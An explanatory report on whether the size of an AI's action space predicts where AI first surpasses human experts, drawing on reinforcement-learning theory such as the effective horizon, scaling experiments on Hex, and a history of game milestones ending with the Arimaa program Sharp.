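# Does the size of the action space predict where AI will first exceed human experts?

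## What is an action space, and what counts as exceeding human experts?

An agent's action space is the set of choices open to it at one decision. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on the rule that AI will overtake human experts first in narrow domains, where the action space contains only a few distinct choices and the result of a choice comes back quickly. In the strongest form of this rule, AI would pass the experts in roughly the order given by how many choices each skilled activity offers, whether those choices form a list or a continuous range, and how soon a mistake shows. Board games would come near the start of that order and running a hospital near the end. If the rule is right, governments and laboratories can use it to decide which dangerous abilities to prepare for first.

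Versions of the rule predate current AI systems. In a 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne argued that computers do well where people can quantify the criteria for success and easily check them. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) lists eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The number of choices is not among the eight, which include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of digital examples, clear feedback on a definable goal, and no long chains of reasoning that rely on common sense. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell make an exception for Go and chess, which do need long reasoning, because a computer can simulate those games quickly and with perfect accuracy, and so generate millions of labelled examples.

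The popular rule combines three claims. The first is that AI will exceed human experts sooner in domains with few choices than in domains with many. The second is that it will do so sooner where choices are discrete, so that an agent could read them off a list, than where they are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. The third is that it will do so sooner where feedback is fast than where it is slow. People probably conflate these claims because chess has all three properties, but other domains can have some without the others. A doctor choosing between two drugs has a tiny, discrete action space but may wait years to learn which drug was better. An operator who turns a valve to keep a tank at a steady temperature makes a continuous choice and sees the result within minutes.

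The three claims are not the only possible ones. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that the 2013 forecast failed because language models came to perform many tasks that nobody had specified step by step. He still thinks clear criteria matter, but because they make it easier to improve a model by trial and error. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has a large advantage in data and where the human brain has no unusually efficient method of its own. AI should therefore reach human level in scientific reasoning before perception and movement, which evolution has had far longer to improve.

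These accounts suggest four candidate predictors. The first is the size of the action space, which is the number of choices available. The second is feedback, which is information about how good an action or answer was, and it can be fast or slow, reliable or noisy. The third is the prior, which is the probabilities a system assigns to possible actions before it practises the task, usually learned from data. The fourth is the human baseline, which is the people the AI is compared with and their measured performance, and it is easier to exceed when those experts are weak.

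### Basic terms

Most of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In supervised learning, the most common alternative, the program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Tic-tac-toe can illustrate all the terms.

A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as an arrangement of crosses and noughts on a tic-tac-toe board. The *state space* is the set of all states, and legal play can reach 5,478 of them. An *action* is one choice, here placing a mark in an empty square. The *action space* is the set of available actions, which has nine members for the first move and eight for the reply. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise a corner" is the beginning of one. The *reward*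 is a number that measures success, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In tic-tac-toe it arrives only when the game is over, and it does not show which moves earned it.

The *horizon* is the number of decisions between the start of a task and its end, which in tic-tac-toe is at most nine, counting both players' moves. The *branching factor* is the average number of legal moves per turn. In a game that fills the board, the players have nine options, then eight, and so on down to one, for an average of five. Players can reach the same position by different routes, so there are 255,168 possible games but only 5,478 positions. For bigger games, a common rough estimate of the number of possible games is *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the branching factor and *d* is the average game length in turns.

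A program can learn tic-tac-toe by *self-play*, playing against copies of itself and raising the probability of moves that preceded wins. It needs a *simulator*, a program that imitates the domain so that practice runs faster than reality, and a *checker*, a procedure that tests whether a result is right with little computation. For tic-tac-toe, a few lines of code can serve as both. A program first trained on a thousand human games would start with a prior that favours the centre square, and would need less practice.

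### One task, several action spaces

The size of an action space depends partly on the domain and partly on how someone chose to describe it.

Take Arimaa, a board game whose inventor wanted it to be hard for computers. The players use a chessboard, and a turn consists of up to four steps, most of which move one piece by one square. Haskin, in *A Look at the Arimaa Branching Factor*, took 23,022 games from the years 2002 to 2005 and had a program generate every distinct reply at each of their 1.27 million turns. Giving each game equal weight, he found a mean of 17,281 possible turns, against about 35 possible moves in chess. (The mean hides a wide spread. The median was 14,889, one turn offered 219,909 possibilities, and giving each move number equal weight lowered the mean to 13,108.)

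If the player instead chooses one step at a time, about 11.5 options per step are enough to give 17,281 combinations over four steps. The real number of options per step is somewhat higher, because different orders of steps often end in the same position and Haskin counted such duplicates once, but it is still far closer to the number of options in chess than to 17,281. The game also becomes longer, with an average of 92 turns turning into up to 368 steps. The estimated total number of games stays the same, because 17,281 to the power 92 equals 11.5 to the power 368, apart from rounding. The difference in options is even larger in the opening of an Arimaa game, where each player arranges sixteen pieces of six kinds in one of 64,864,800 ways, but a player who fills the squares one by one never has more than six options.

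The size of the action space in writing also depends on how one describes the task. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Writing an essay of 1,000 tokens is then either one choice among 50,000 to the power 1,000 possibilities, a number with about 4,700 digits, or a thousand choices among 50,000. Somebody who types the essay letter by letter makes several thousand choices among fewer than a hundred keys. One can also break any finite choice into yes-or-no questions, fifteen for an average Arimaa turn and sixteen for a token, so every discrete task can be described with an action space of two.

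The line between discrete and continuous choices is not much firmer. An engineer can divide a steering wheel's range into a hundred positions and have the driving program choose among them. For continuous choices, it makes more sense to count dimensions than options, because the number of options multiplies with each added dimension. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combined settings.

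Anyone who claims that AI will first exceed human experts in domains with small action spaces should define what counts as one decision, and should give the number of decisions in a task (the horizon) as well as the number of options at each one. Otherwise, a forecaster who knows the outcome can always find a description that makes the action space look small in the domain where AI succeeded first. Feedback is harder to redescribe, because splitting a turn into steps or a text into letters doesn't make the verdict on the game or the essay come any sooner.

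### Meanings of "exceed"

The other half of the rule, overtaking human experts, is just as loose, because it leaves open which experts count. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale on which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI by the share of skilled adults it matches. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go, are rated virtuoso, one level below superhuman.

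A percentile means little until we know who was in the sample. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving the machine and a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools, and reporting the percentage of people the machine outperforms. That sample suits their aim of measuring general intelligence, but it would be a poor test of expertise. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a radiologist, so even a very bad radiologist reads X-rays better than 99% of adults. They also explain that "better than the best human" is an awkward standard because the maximum of a sample depends on who took part, and its margin of error is hard to estimate. Samples of experts are often tiny, too. CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia, outscored three of the four radiologists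 in its study, but a sample of four is too small to tell us much about the profession.

The bar can also be set above any individual expert. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The definition limits those experts to the technology of 2010 because people perform better with better tools, so the human baseline would otherwise rise as AI improves. In the limit, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it.

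Whether a system exceeds human experts also depends on the opponent, because a system that wins on average can still lose to someone who studies it. In 2002 researchers at the University of Alberta built PsOpti, a program for limit Texas hold'em, the form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Its unconventional play confused most of the people who faced it, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a survey of machine skill in five areas. But the professional Gautam Rao noticed that it did not model its opponent, and beat it by exploiting that. The university took until 2015 to produce Cepheus, whose strategy for two-player limit hold'em leaves an opponent essentially nothing to exploit.

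A forum post, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, describes a similar gap in the video game StarCraft II, where DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a top professional in ordinary play but lost to people who used tactics aimed at the machine. One commenter suggested reporting two figures: the highest-ranked player whom the system beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked player who beats it more than 60% of the time. The commenter admits that the thresholds are arbitrary, but the idea is sound because an opponent who knows where a system is weak will exploit that weakness, so even a 95% win rate doesn't show that the system would beat that opponent.

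Cost and speed also matter. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which ordinary paid workers average about 64%. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and spent around $3,000 per puzzle, while a person costs about $5. Whether o3 exceeded people therefore depends on whether cost counts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and they cite price falls averaging thirteenfold a year for a given benchmark score. At those rates a 600-fold gap closes in roughly two and a half to five years, so AI would exceed people at a human's cost that much later than it first did so at any cost. Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a separate measure, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

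The date when machines overtook humans at chess depends on the standard used. Strength is normally measured by Elo rating, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will take. A beginner has a rating of about 800 and a professional about 2,200. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), machines reached the beginner's level by 1957, though the evidence for so early a rating is thin. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which most people would give as the year machines overtook humans, but one match does not establish who is stronger overall. The first program rated above any human was Rybka, in 2006, with 2,902 against Kasparov's 2,851. That lead predicts only about 57% of the points, and the year is approximate because the programs earned their ratings mostly against one another. By July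 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, which predicts about 98% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his record 2,882. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record is partly due to what top players have learned from machines.

The champion's match and the higher rating are thus nine years apart, in a domain with unusually good records. This gap matters for any test of the forecasting rule because people tend to say AI has surpassed humans at a game when it beats the world champion, but at a profession when it outperforms a handful of ordinary members. Mixing the two standards makes games look late and professions look early, regardless of the size of their action spaces.

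### AI in December 2026

Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as already superhuman in many respects, but not yet general enough to count as human-level overall. The achievements they list for 2026 include a proof by OpenAI's system that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. They also list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system produced in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. In software, AI helped translate Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and an OpenAI system found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

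## Why would fewer choices make a task easier for a machine?

A combination lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible combinations, and only one opens it. A failed attempt rules out only the combination that was tried. Someone who tries them in random order has an even chance of opening the lock within 5,000 attempts, and no strategy improves on that. The lock would be easier to open with fewer digits per dial, and this is the basic argument for why fewer choices should make a task easier for a machine.

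In reinforcement learning, setting a dial is an action, so the lock has an action space of ten and a horizon of four. With A actions and a horizon of T, there are A^T (A to the power T) possible sequences. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that this number determines the worst-case learning time in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They measured learning time as the number of steps a learner needs for an even chance of finding the best policy. Trying half the sequences in random order takes at most T × A^T / 2 steps, apart from rounding, or 20,000 dial settings for the lock. Every learning algorithm needs nearly that many steps in at least one environment with the same A and T.

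Lengthening the horizon raises this number faster than enlarging the action space does. Twenty digits per dial instead of ten would give 160,000 combinations, sixteen times as many. Eight dials instead of four would give 100 million, ten thousand times as many. So even in the worst case, the number of options at each decision matters less than the number of decisions. A^T is a better measure of size than the action space alone in one respect, because it hardly changes when someone redescribes the task, for example by splitting an Arimaa turn into steps.

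Suppose instead that each dial on the lock clicks when it reaches the right digit. Then opening the lock takes at most ten settings per dial, or forty in all, and the effort grows with A × T instead of A^T. Most real tasks give more feedback than the silent lock but less than the clicking one.

### Looking ahead in games

The number of choices also limits how far ahead a program can search. With b legal moves at each turn, a program must examine b^d lines of play to cover every possibility d moves ahead. In chess b is about 35, so looking 16 moves ahead (eight by each side) means examining 35^16 lines, or about 5 × 10^24. In Arimaa, where a player has about 17,000 possible turns to choose from, examining that many lines would reach only about six turns ahead, three by each side.

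No computer examines that many lines. Chess programs stop considering a move as soon as they find a reply that refutes it. In the best case, this pruning reduces the number of lines to roughly its square root, which for chess is 35^8, or about 2 × 10^12. Pruning works in Arimaa too, so the ratio between the two depths doesn't change. Faster hardware also helps less in Arimaa. Without pruning, a thousand times more computing power lets a program search about two single moves deeper in chess, but less than one turn deeper in Arimaa.

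(One could object that six Arimaa turns contain up to 24 steps, so that the Arimaa program looks further ahead than the chess program. That is true if we count steps, but what matters for good play is how many of the opponent's replies the program has considered, and there it sees three instead of eight.)

This assumes that the program has to examine every legal move. If a prior reduced the 17,000 turns to the 35 most plausible, the program could look 16 turns ahead again, but it might overlook a good turn that the prior ranked low.

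Varying a game's size while keeping its rules fixed helps show how much size matters to a program that learns such a prior. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In AlphaZero, a neural network learns by self-play, and a tree search improves on the network's first guesses. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play.

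Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, and the computation needed for any improvement over random play by four. Going from the smallest board, 3×3, to the largest, 9×9, takes six such steps, so perfect play requires about 7^6, or 118,000, times as much computation, although the board has only nine times as many opening moves. The difficulty didn't jump suddenly at any board size, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

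This is the best evidence that size matters when the rules stay the same. But computation grew far less than in the worst case, where it would grow in proportion to the number of possible games. Players can fill 9 cells in 362,880 orders and 81 cells in about 6 × 10^120, so the number of possible games rose by a factor of roughly 10^115, while computation rose by a factor of 10^5. (Many games end before the board is full, but that hardly changes the comparison.) The networks must have learned things about some positions that also held for a vast number of others. Jones also found that learning can replace search. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times more computation needed only about one fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength.

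There are two reasons to be cautious about the factor of seven. First, a larger Hex board gives players more options but also makes the game longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the action space from that of the horizon. Second, Jones measured the computation needed for perfect play, not for beating people, and a bigger board is harder for human experts too. The gap in Elo rating between random and perfect play widened by about 500 points with each step in board size, which leaves more room for human play that is strong but far from perfect. If people fall further short of perfect play as the board grows, the computation needed to overtake them could grow by less than sevenfold.

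### The effective horizon

Hex is only one game, but Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that would predict where reinforcement learning succeeds across many tasks. They collected 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari video games, 55 from Procgen (a set of games with computer-generated levels), and 33 small grid worlds in which an agent has to find its way to a goal. They shortened most of the games to between 10 and 200 decisions so that a program could list every reachable state, though some environments had tens of millions of them. This let them calculate the exact value of every action, which researchers normally can't do. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for up to five million steps in each environment. Both explore largely by acting at random. PPO found a best possible policy in 95 of the 155 environments, and DQN in 117.

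Suppose an agent scores each action by the average total reward it would get from taking that action and then playing at random until the end. The complete lists show that always taking the action with the highest score is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51. In many popular test environments, it seems that an agent could get enough information from random play to play perfectly.

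They built a simple algorithm on this regularity, called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It has two settings, the number of steps to search exhaustively (k) and the number of random trials (m), and works as follows:

1. From the starting state, list every possible sequence of k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each episode, carry out the sequence and then act at random until the end.
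3. Average the total reward over the m episodes.
4. Find the sequence with the highest average, keep its first action and discard the rest.
5. Make that action the permanent opening move, go on to the next decision, and repeat until all T decisions have an action.

GORP runs T rounds, each with A^k sequences, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode, for a total of T² × A^k × m steps. Since m is some power of A, we can write the total as T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A(m). Laidlaw and colleagues call H the *effective horizon* when k is chosen to make H as small as possible and m is the lowest number of episodes that gives GORP an even chance of success. With three actions, ten decisions, k = 1 and m = 9, H is 1 + 2 = 3 and GORP needs 100 × 27 = 2,700 steps, compared with a worst case of 295,250 for a task of that size.

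GORP needs more trials when the best action is only slightly better than the next best. The upper bound on the number of trials, m, grows with the inverse square of the gap between their average results, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the bound.

For the silent lock, H is about as long as the full horizon, because random play almost never opens it. If every correct action earns a point, H stays small and barely grows with the length of the task. H is just as small if the agent receives all its points at the end, because a good first action still raises the average total. So late feedback within an episode is not a problem in itself, as long as a partly correct attempt scores better than a completely wrong one. Slow feedback can still be a problem in the real world, where an episode might be a two-year drug trial and GORP would need thousands of them.

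The Atari game Freeway, in which the player moves a chicken forward or back across a busy road or keeps it still, shows how much H can matter. The first 50 decisions take 25 seconds of play, and the worst-case formula gives 50 × 3^50 / 2, or about 1.8 × 10^25 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues put the effective horizon at no more than 8.1, which gives 2,500 × 3^8.1, or about 18 million steps. PPO needed 329,000 and DQN 40,000. For PPO, the estimate based on H is about 55 times too high, while the worst-case figure is more than 10^19 times too high. Other versions of the game are much easier or harder with the same three actions. With ten decisions, the bound on H is 4.3 and PPO needed only 2,000 steps, while with a hundred decisions, the bound is 55.4 and PPO had not found the best policy after five million steps.

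The following table compares five formulas. The rank correlation covers only the environments that PPO solved. A correlation of 1 means that a formula ranks those environments in exactly the order of the number of steps PPO needed, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The last column gives the share of all 155 environments for which the formula correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

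| Formula | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Success of PPO predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T × A^T / 2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% |
| States × actions × horizon | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% |
| Effective horizon, T² × A^H | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% |

"States × actions × horizon" is how much exploration a learner needs if it deliberately tries every action in every state. The covering length is the number of episodes it needs to try them all by acting at random. The planning window is the number of steps it has to search if it ignores all later rewards.

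Predicting that PPO always succeeds would be correct in 61% of the environments, so the worst-case formula is barely better than no formula. The effective horizon predicts how many samples PPO needs about as well as one could hope. The numbers of samples that PPO and DQN need have a rank correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon predicts PPO's number about as well as running DQN would.

### The number of actions on its own

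The table doesn't show that the size of the action space is irrelevant. The worst-case formula combines A with T, and because T is in the exponent and varies from 10 to 200, variation in T far outweighs variation in A, which ranges only from 3 to 18.

Laidlaw and colleagues' detailed results allow a somewhat cleaner comparison, because 28 of the Atari environments last exactly ten decisions. PPO solved slightly fewer of the environments with eighteen actions (8 of 13) than of those with nine or fewer (10 of 13), but it was faster on the ones it solved, taking a median of 43,500 steps rather than 168,000.

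The most extreme cases are Seaquest and Skiing. In Seaquest, a submarine game with eighteen actions, PPO found the best policy after 4,000 steps. In Skiing, which has three actions, it still had not found the best policy after five million steps, although trying all 59,049 possible sequences would have taken fewer than 600,000. By the worst-case formula, Seaquest should have been about 60 million times harder than Skiing. The effective horizon is 1.2 for Seaquest and 10 for Skiing.

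So few games give only weak evidence about the difference between six actions and eighteen, and no evidence about action spaces of thousands. Atari's eighteen actions are nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button, and many of them have nearly the same effect.

The formula for the number of trials GORP needs suggests that the number of actions should matter more when the algorithm has to look further ahead. If looking one step ahead is enough (k = 1), doubling the number of actions doubles the total number of trials, provided that each action still needs the same number. In Skiing k is 8, so doubling the actions would multiply the total by 2^8, or 256. A large action space therefore adds much more work when only a long, exact sequence reveals the right action than when the results of random play are enough to identify it.

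Changing the rewards or the prior can also make a task easier or harder, even when the actions and the horizon stay the same. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal or opening a door. Changes in the effective horizon correlated only moderately with changes in the steps needed (0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN), but formulas that use only the numbers of states, actions and decisions predict no change.

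In 82 environments, they also started PPO from policies trained on human play or on similar levels, and they report that the effective horizon predicted how much this helped. The lock shows why a prior can matter so much. Suppose a burglar has a hunch about each dial that is right half the time. Each attempt then has a one in sixteen chance of opening the lock, and eleven attempts give a better than even chance. These odds are the same whether each dial has ten digits or 50,000, which is roughly the number of tokens a language model chooses from.

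### Limits of the effective horizon

The effective horizon is hard to use for forecasting, mainly because calculating it requires a complete list of states and their rewards. Nobody has such a list for medical diagnosis or for writing a novel, so the measure is more useful for explaining why a task was easy than for predicting which task will be easy next.

It also leaves out generalisation, which means applying what worked in one situation to another. For the first 15 seconds of the video game Pong, the formula gives about 5 billion steps. GORP needed more than 80 million, but PPO needed 141,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that PPO learns to hit the ball once and repeats this each time the ball returns, whereas GORP learns every moment of the game separately.

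The original environments were also deterministic. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. GORP depends on returning to exactly the same state many times, and it solved only 26 of the 155 altered environments. They then devised SQIRL, which keeps the random exploration and short search but uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions in states it has never seen. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It did well in 85% of the environments that both standard algorithms solved, and never succeeded where both failed. The number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed. SQIRL was tuned separately for each environment, which makes its results look better,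 but its pattern of success and failure is hard to explain unless PPO relies on the same properties of the tasks.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers some support from outside this group. It examined a simple way of getting a policy from a predictive model, which is to have the model predict what an agent would do if it were going to succeed. In 140 small random environments, each with between 4 and 122 states, the resulting policies tended to be more inconsistent where the estimated effective horizon was longer.

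### Actions that resemble one another

Pong suggests a deeper reason why size can mislead. Many of the situations or actions we count may be the same for practical purposes. In one game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and a player who can't move loses. The pile can be any size, so there are infinitely many states, but they fall into only three kinds, according to the remainder when the number of stones is divided by three. A player who faces a multiple of three loses against correct play, because the opponent can answer one stone with two and two stones with one. In every other position, the winning move is to take the remainder.

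This version has only two actions, but the trick works with any number of them. If players may take up to 999 stones, the winning rule is to leave a multiple of 1,000. A branching factor of 999 would make searching ahead impractical, but it doesn't hinder a program that applies the rule. How the program represents the pile still matters, because one that treats 5,001 stones and 6,001 stones as unrelated has to learn separately that taking one stone is the right move in each case.

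Few tasks have such a neat structure, but a similar saving is possible whenever actions resemble one another. Suppose a service recommends films from a catalogue of 100,000. If it learns about each film separately, it has to show every film to somebody. It can instead describe each film by twenty features, such as length and genre, and learn how much viewers care about each feature. It then learns something about the whole catalogue from each rating, and the number of ratings it needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of films.

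The same reasoning weakens the claim that machines will succeed sooner where choices are discrete. A steering wheel has infinitely many positions, but it may be easier to learn to use than a lock dial with ten digits. This is because a driver who tries turning the wheel by ten degrees learns a good deal about turning it by eleven, while someone who tries 4 on the lock learns nothing about 5.

In theory, the number of trials grows fastest with the number of actions when a learner applies nothing it learns about one action to the others. According to *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation* (2025), the best general guarantee on the number of trials for a learner without a model of its environment is proportional to SA × log(SA), where S is the number of states. For a fixed S, that grows only slightly faster than the number of actions. This is consistent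 with the A^T argument because in the silent lock every partial combination is a separate state, so S is itself about as large as A^T. A large action space adds much less difficulty when different sequences of actions lead back to the same states, as in tic-tac-toe.

Learners that share information between actions can do far better. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) considers systems such as online shops, in which every product has its own set of unknown parameters. Its methods have guarantees that depend on an "effective number of actions" far below the actual number. If one set of weights serves all products and their relevant features are known, the guarantees don't depend on the actual number at all. But good features can be hard to find, so a shop might prefer to learn about each product separately.

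*Greedy Is Enough* (2026) studies AI agents that can call on a huge number of software tools, only a few of which are useful. In this setting, the number of trials an agent needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tools. With ten useful tools, going from a thousand tools to a million requires about 2.5 times as many trials. A method that doesn't exploit the rarity of useful tools may need a thousand times as many for the same increase. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) has a similar result for agents that must earn rewards while respecting a limit, such as a budget. Apart from the complexity of the features, its guarantees depend on the number of actions only logarithmically.

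Action spaces also become enormous when several agents act at once, because their options multiply. Ten players with five actions each have 5^10, or nearly ten million, joint actions. In a certain class of these games, each player prepares for the worst plausible version of the environment. Earlier guarantees for learning a stable set of strategies in this class had requirements that grew with the number of joint actions. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) presents an algorithm whose requirements depend only on the largest number of actions available to any one player, which is five in this example.

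These results are mathematical guarantees under stated assumptions, so they don't establish how common the helpful structure is in medicine, engineering or war. They do give forecasters a reason to estimate how much the options have in common, as well as how many there are. A million options that differ in twenty relevant ways can be easier to learn about than a thousand that have nothing in common. Finding out which kind a task offers usually takes some experience with it.

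## Did games fall in order of their size?

Games are the cleanest test of the rule because they have fixed rules, a clear winner and usually a date when a program beat a famous player. The table below lists thirteen games in the order that programs reached the level of champions or other leading players. Most of the size estimates come from *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs.

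| Game | Choices at one decision | Positions | Hidden information | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | about 20 | 10^20 | no, but dice | 1992 | TD-Gammon played at championship level |
| Checkers | 3 | 10^18 | no | 1994 | Chinook took the title when Marion Tinsley withdrew, ill, after six draws |
| Chess | 35 | 10^47 | no | 1997 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| Othello | 10 | 10^28 | no | 1997 | Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami 6–0 |
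| Scrabble | 700 | – | yes | 1998 | Maven beat the world champion and runner-up, playing as a team, 6–3 |
| Arimaa | 17,281 | 10^43 | no | 2015 | Sharp beat three strong players 7–2 |
| Go | 250 | 10^170 | no | 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| No-limit poker, two players | up to 20,000 | 10^161 | yes | 2017 | Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Shogi | 92 | 10^71 | no | 2017 | Ponanza beat the titleholder Amahiko Sato 2–0 |
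| StarCraft II | over 10^50 | 10^1685 | yes | 2018 | AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0, on one map |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | – | yes | 2019 | OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, with 17 characters allowed |
| Stratego | 22 | 10^115 | yes | 2025 | Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws |
| Generals.io | up to 4,761 | – | yes | 2026 | A self-taught program beat the two strongest players 189–67 and 32–18 |

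Some of the sizes are debatable. Plaat gives 250 choices for backgammon, apparently counting the possible dice rolls as well as the moves, but a player who has already rolled has only about 20 ways to move. The poker figure counts every whole-dollar bet from a stack of $20,000. The StarCraft figures are estimates for the first game in the series.

The match dates are also only a rough guide to when programs overtook people. A backgammon program beat the world champion in 1979, but it had lucky dice. Othello programs had probably overtaken people some years before 1997, but nobody had arranged a match against the champion. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, the professional association restricted public games against computers from 2005, so programs had probably overtaken people before the 2017 match too.

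The rank correlations below are new calculations from this table, not published results, and the sample is very small. Games from the same year share a rank, and hidden information is coded only as "yes" or "no".

| Predictor | Correlation with year, all games | Correlation with year, games since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at one decision | 0.62 (13 games) | −0.05 (8 games) |
| Positions | 0.84 (10 games) | 0.38 (6 games) |
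| Hidden information | 0.72 (13 games) | 0.79 (8 games) |

Larger games did tend to fall later. If the number of choices and the date were unrelated, a correlation as far from zero as 0.62 would turn up about one time in forty. But most of this correlation comes from the contrast between the small games of the 1990s and the larger games that followed. Among the eight games since 2015, the number of choices does not predict the order. The number of positions is a better predictor, but its correlation depends on which estimates we accept. Plaat reports figures for no-limit poker from 10^18 to 10^161, and using the lower one would reduce the correlation from 0.84 to 0.63. Likewise, counting 250 choices in backgammon would reduce the correlation for choices from 0.62 to 0.49.

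Among the recent games, hidden information predicts the order better than size does. The main exception is Scrabble, where players can't see each other's tiles. The program Maven could mostly ignore this, because a program that knows the whole dictionary can play at championship level just by weighing a word's points against the usefulness of the tiles left over.

These correlations don't establish what caused the order, because the games also differ in how much effort people put into beating them. IBM's team spent eight years on Deep Blue and designed its own chips, while one person wrote Logistello. Only some of the games had prize money. The human opposition also varies. Go has professional players and dedicated schools, while Generals.io, a browser game, has a few thousand active players. A program that beats the best of a few thousand players may be much further from perfect play than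 one that beats the best of millions.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that researchers choose which games to work on. Plaat writes that after Deep Blue's win in 1997, researchers shifted their attention from chess to Go. If researchers tend to start with games they expect to master soon, and they expect small games to be easier, then small games will fall first even if size has little effect on difficulty. The histories of individual games are therefore more informative than the correlations.

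### Arimaa

Arimaa is close to an experiment on the size of the action space. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, published the game in 2002 in response to Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. He offered $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human players before 2020 (Syed, 2015). The program had to run on ordinary desktop hardware, which ruled out special-purpose machines like Deep Blue.

Arimaa, a game designed to be hard for computers, has about as many positions as chess but roughly 500 times as many choices per turn. Human defenders won its annual challenge match against a program convincingly every year from 2004 to 2014. In 2015, David Wu's program Sharp won 28 of 30 screening games against human players and then beat the three official defenders by 7 games to 2. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go about a year later, even though Go has one seventieth as many choices per turn as Arimaa.

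Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* explains that Sharp searched ahead much as chess programs do. Sharp's main innovation was a way to ignore nearly all of the 17,000 possible turns without losing the good ones. In 2011 Wu had trained a statistical model on several thousand games by strong players. The model assigns a strength to each of several thousand features a turn can have, such as capturing a horse or defending a certain square. To get the probability that an expert would choose a turn, it multiplies the strengths of that turn's features and divides the product by the sum of the products for all legal turns. For example, a turn with two features of strengths 3 and 2 has a product of 6. If the products for all legal turns add up to 600, that turn's probability is 1%.

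Wu tested the model on about 21,000 new positions, which averaged 16,567 legal turns each. The model ranked the expert's choice first in only 15% of positions, but in the top 1% in 81% of them and in the top 20% in more than 99%. Sharp could therefore search most turns less deeply with little risk.

The model took about a tenth of a second to rank the turns in one position, so Sharp could use it only for the position on the board, not for the many positions it considered while looking ahead. For those, Wu wrote rules that directly generate urgent turns, such as rescuing a threatened piece or attacking the defender of an important square. The rules generated only about 3% of legal turns, but by Sharp's own scoring, the best of these gained on average about 97% as much over doing nothing as an expert's turn did. Adding the rules raised Sharp's rating by 80 points, more than any other single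 change to its search in several years. All the improvements of the last two years together added more than 600 points.

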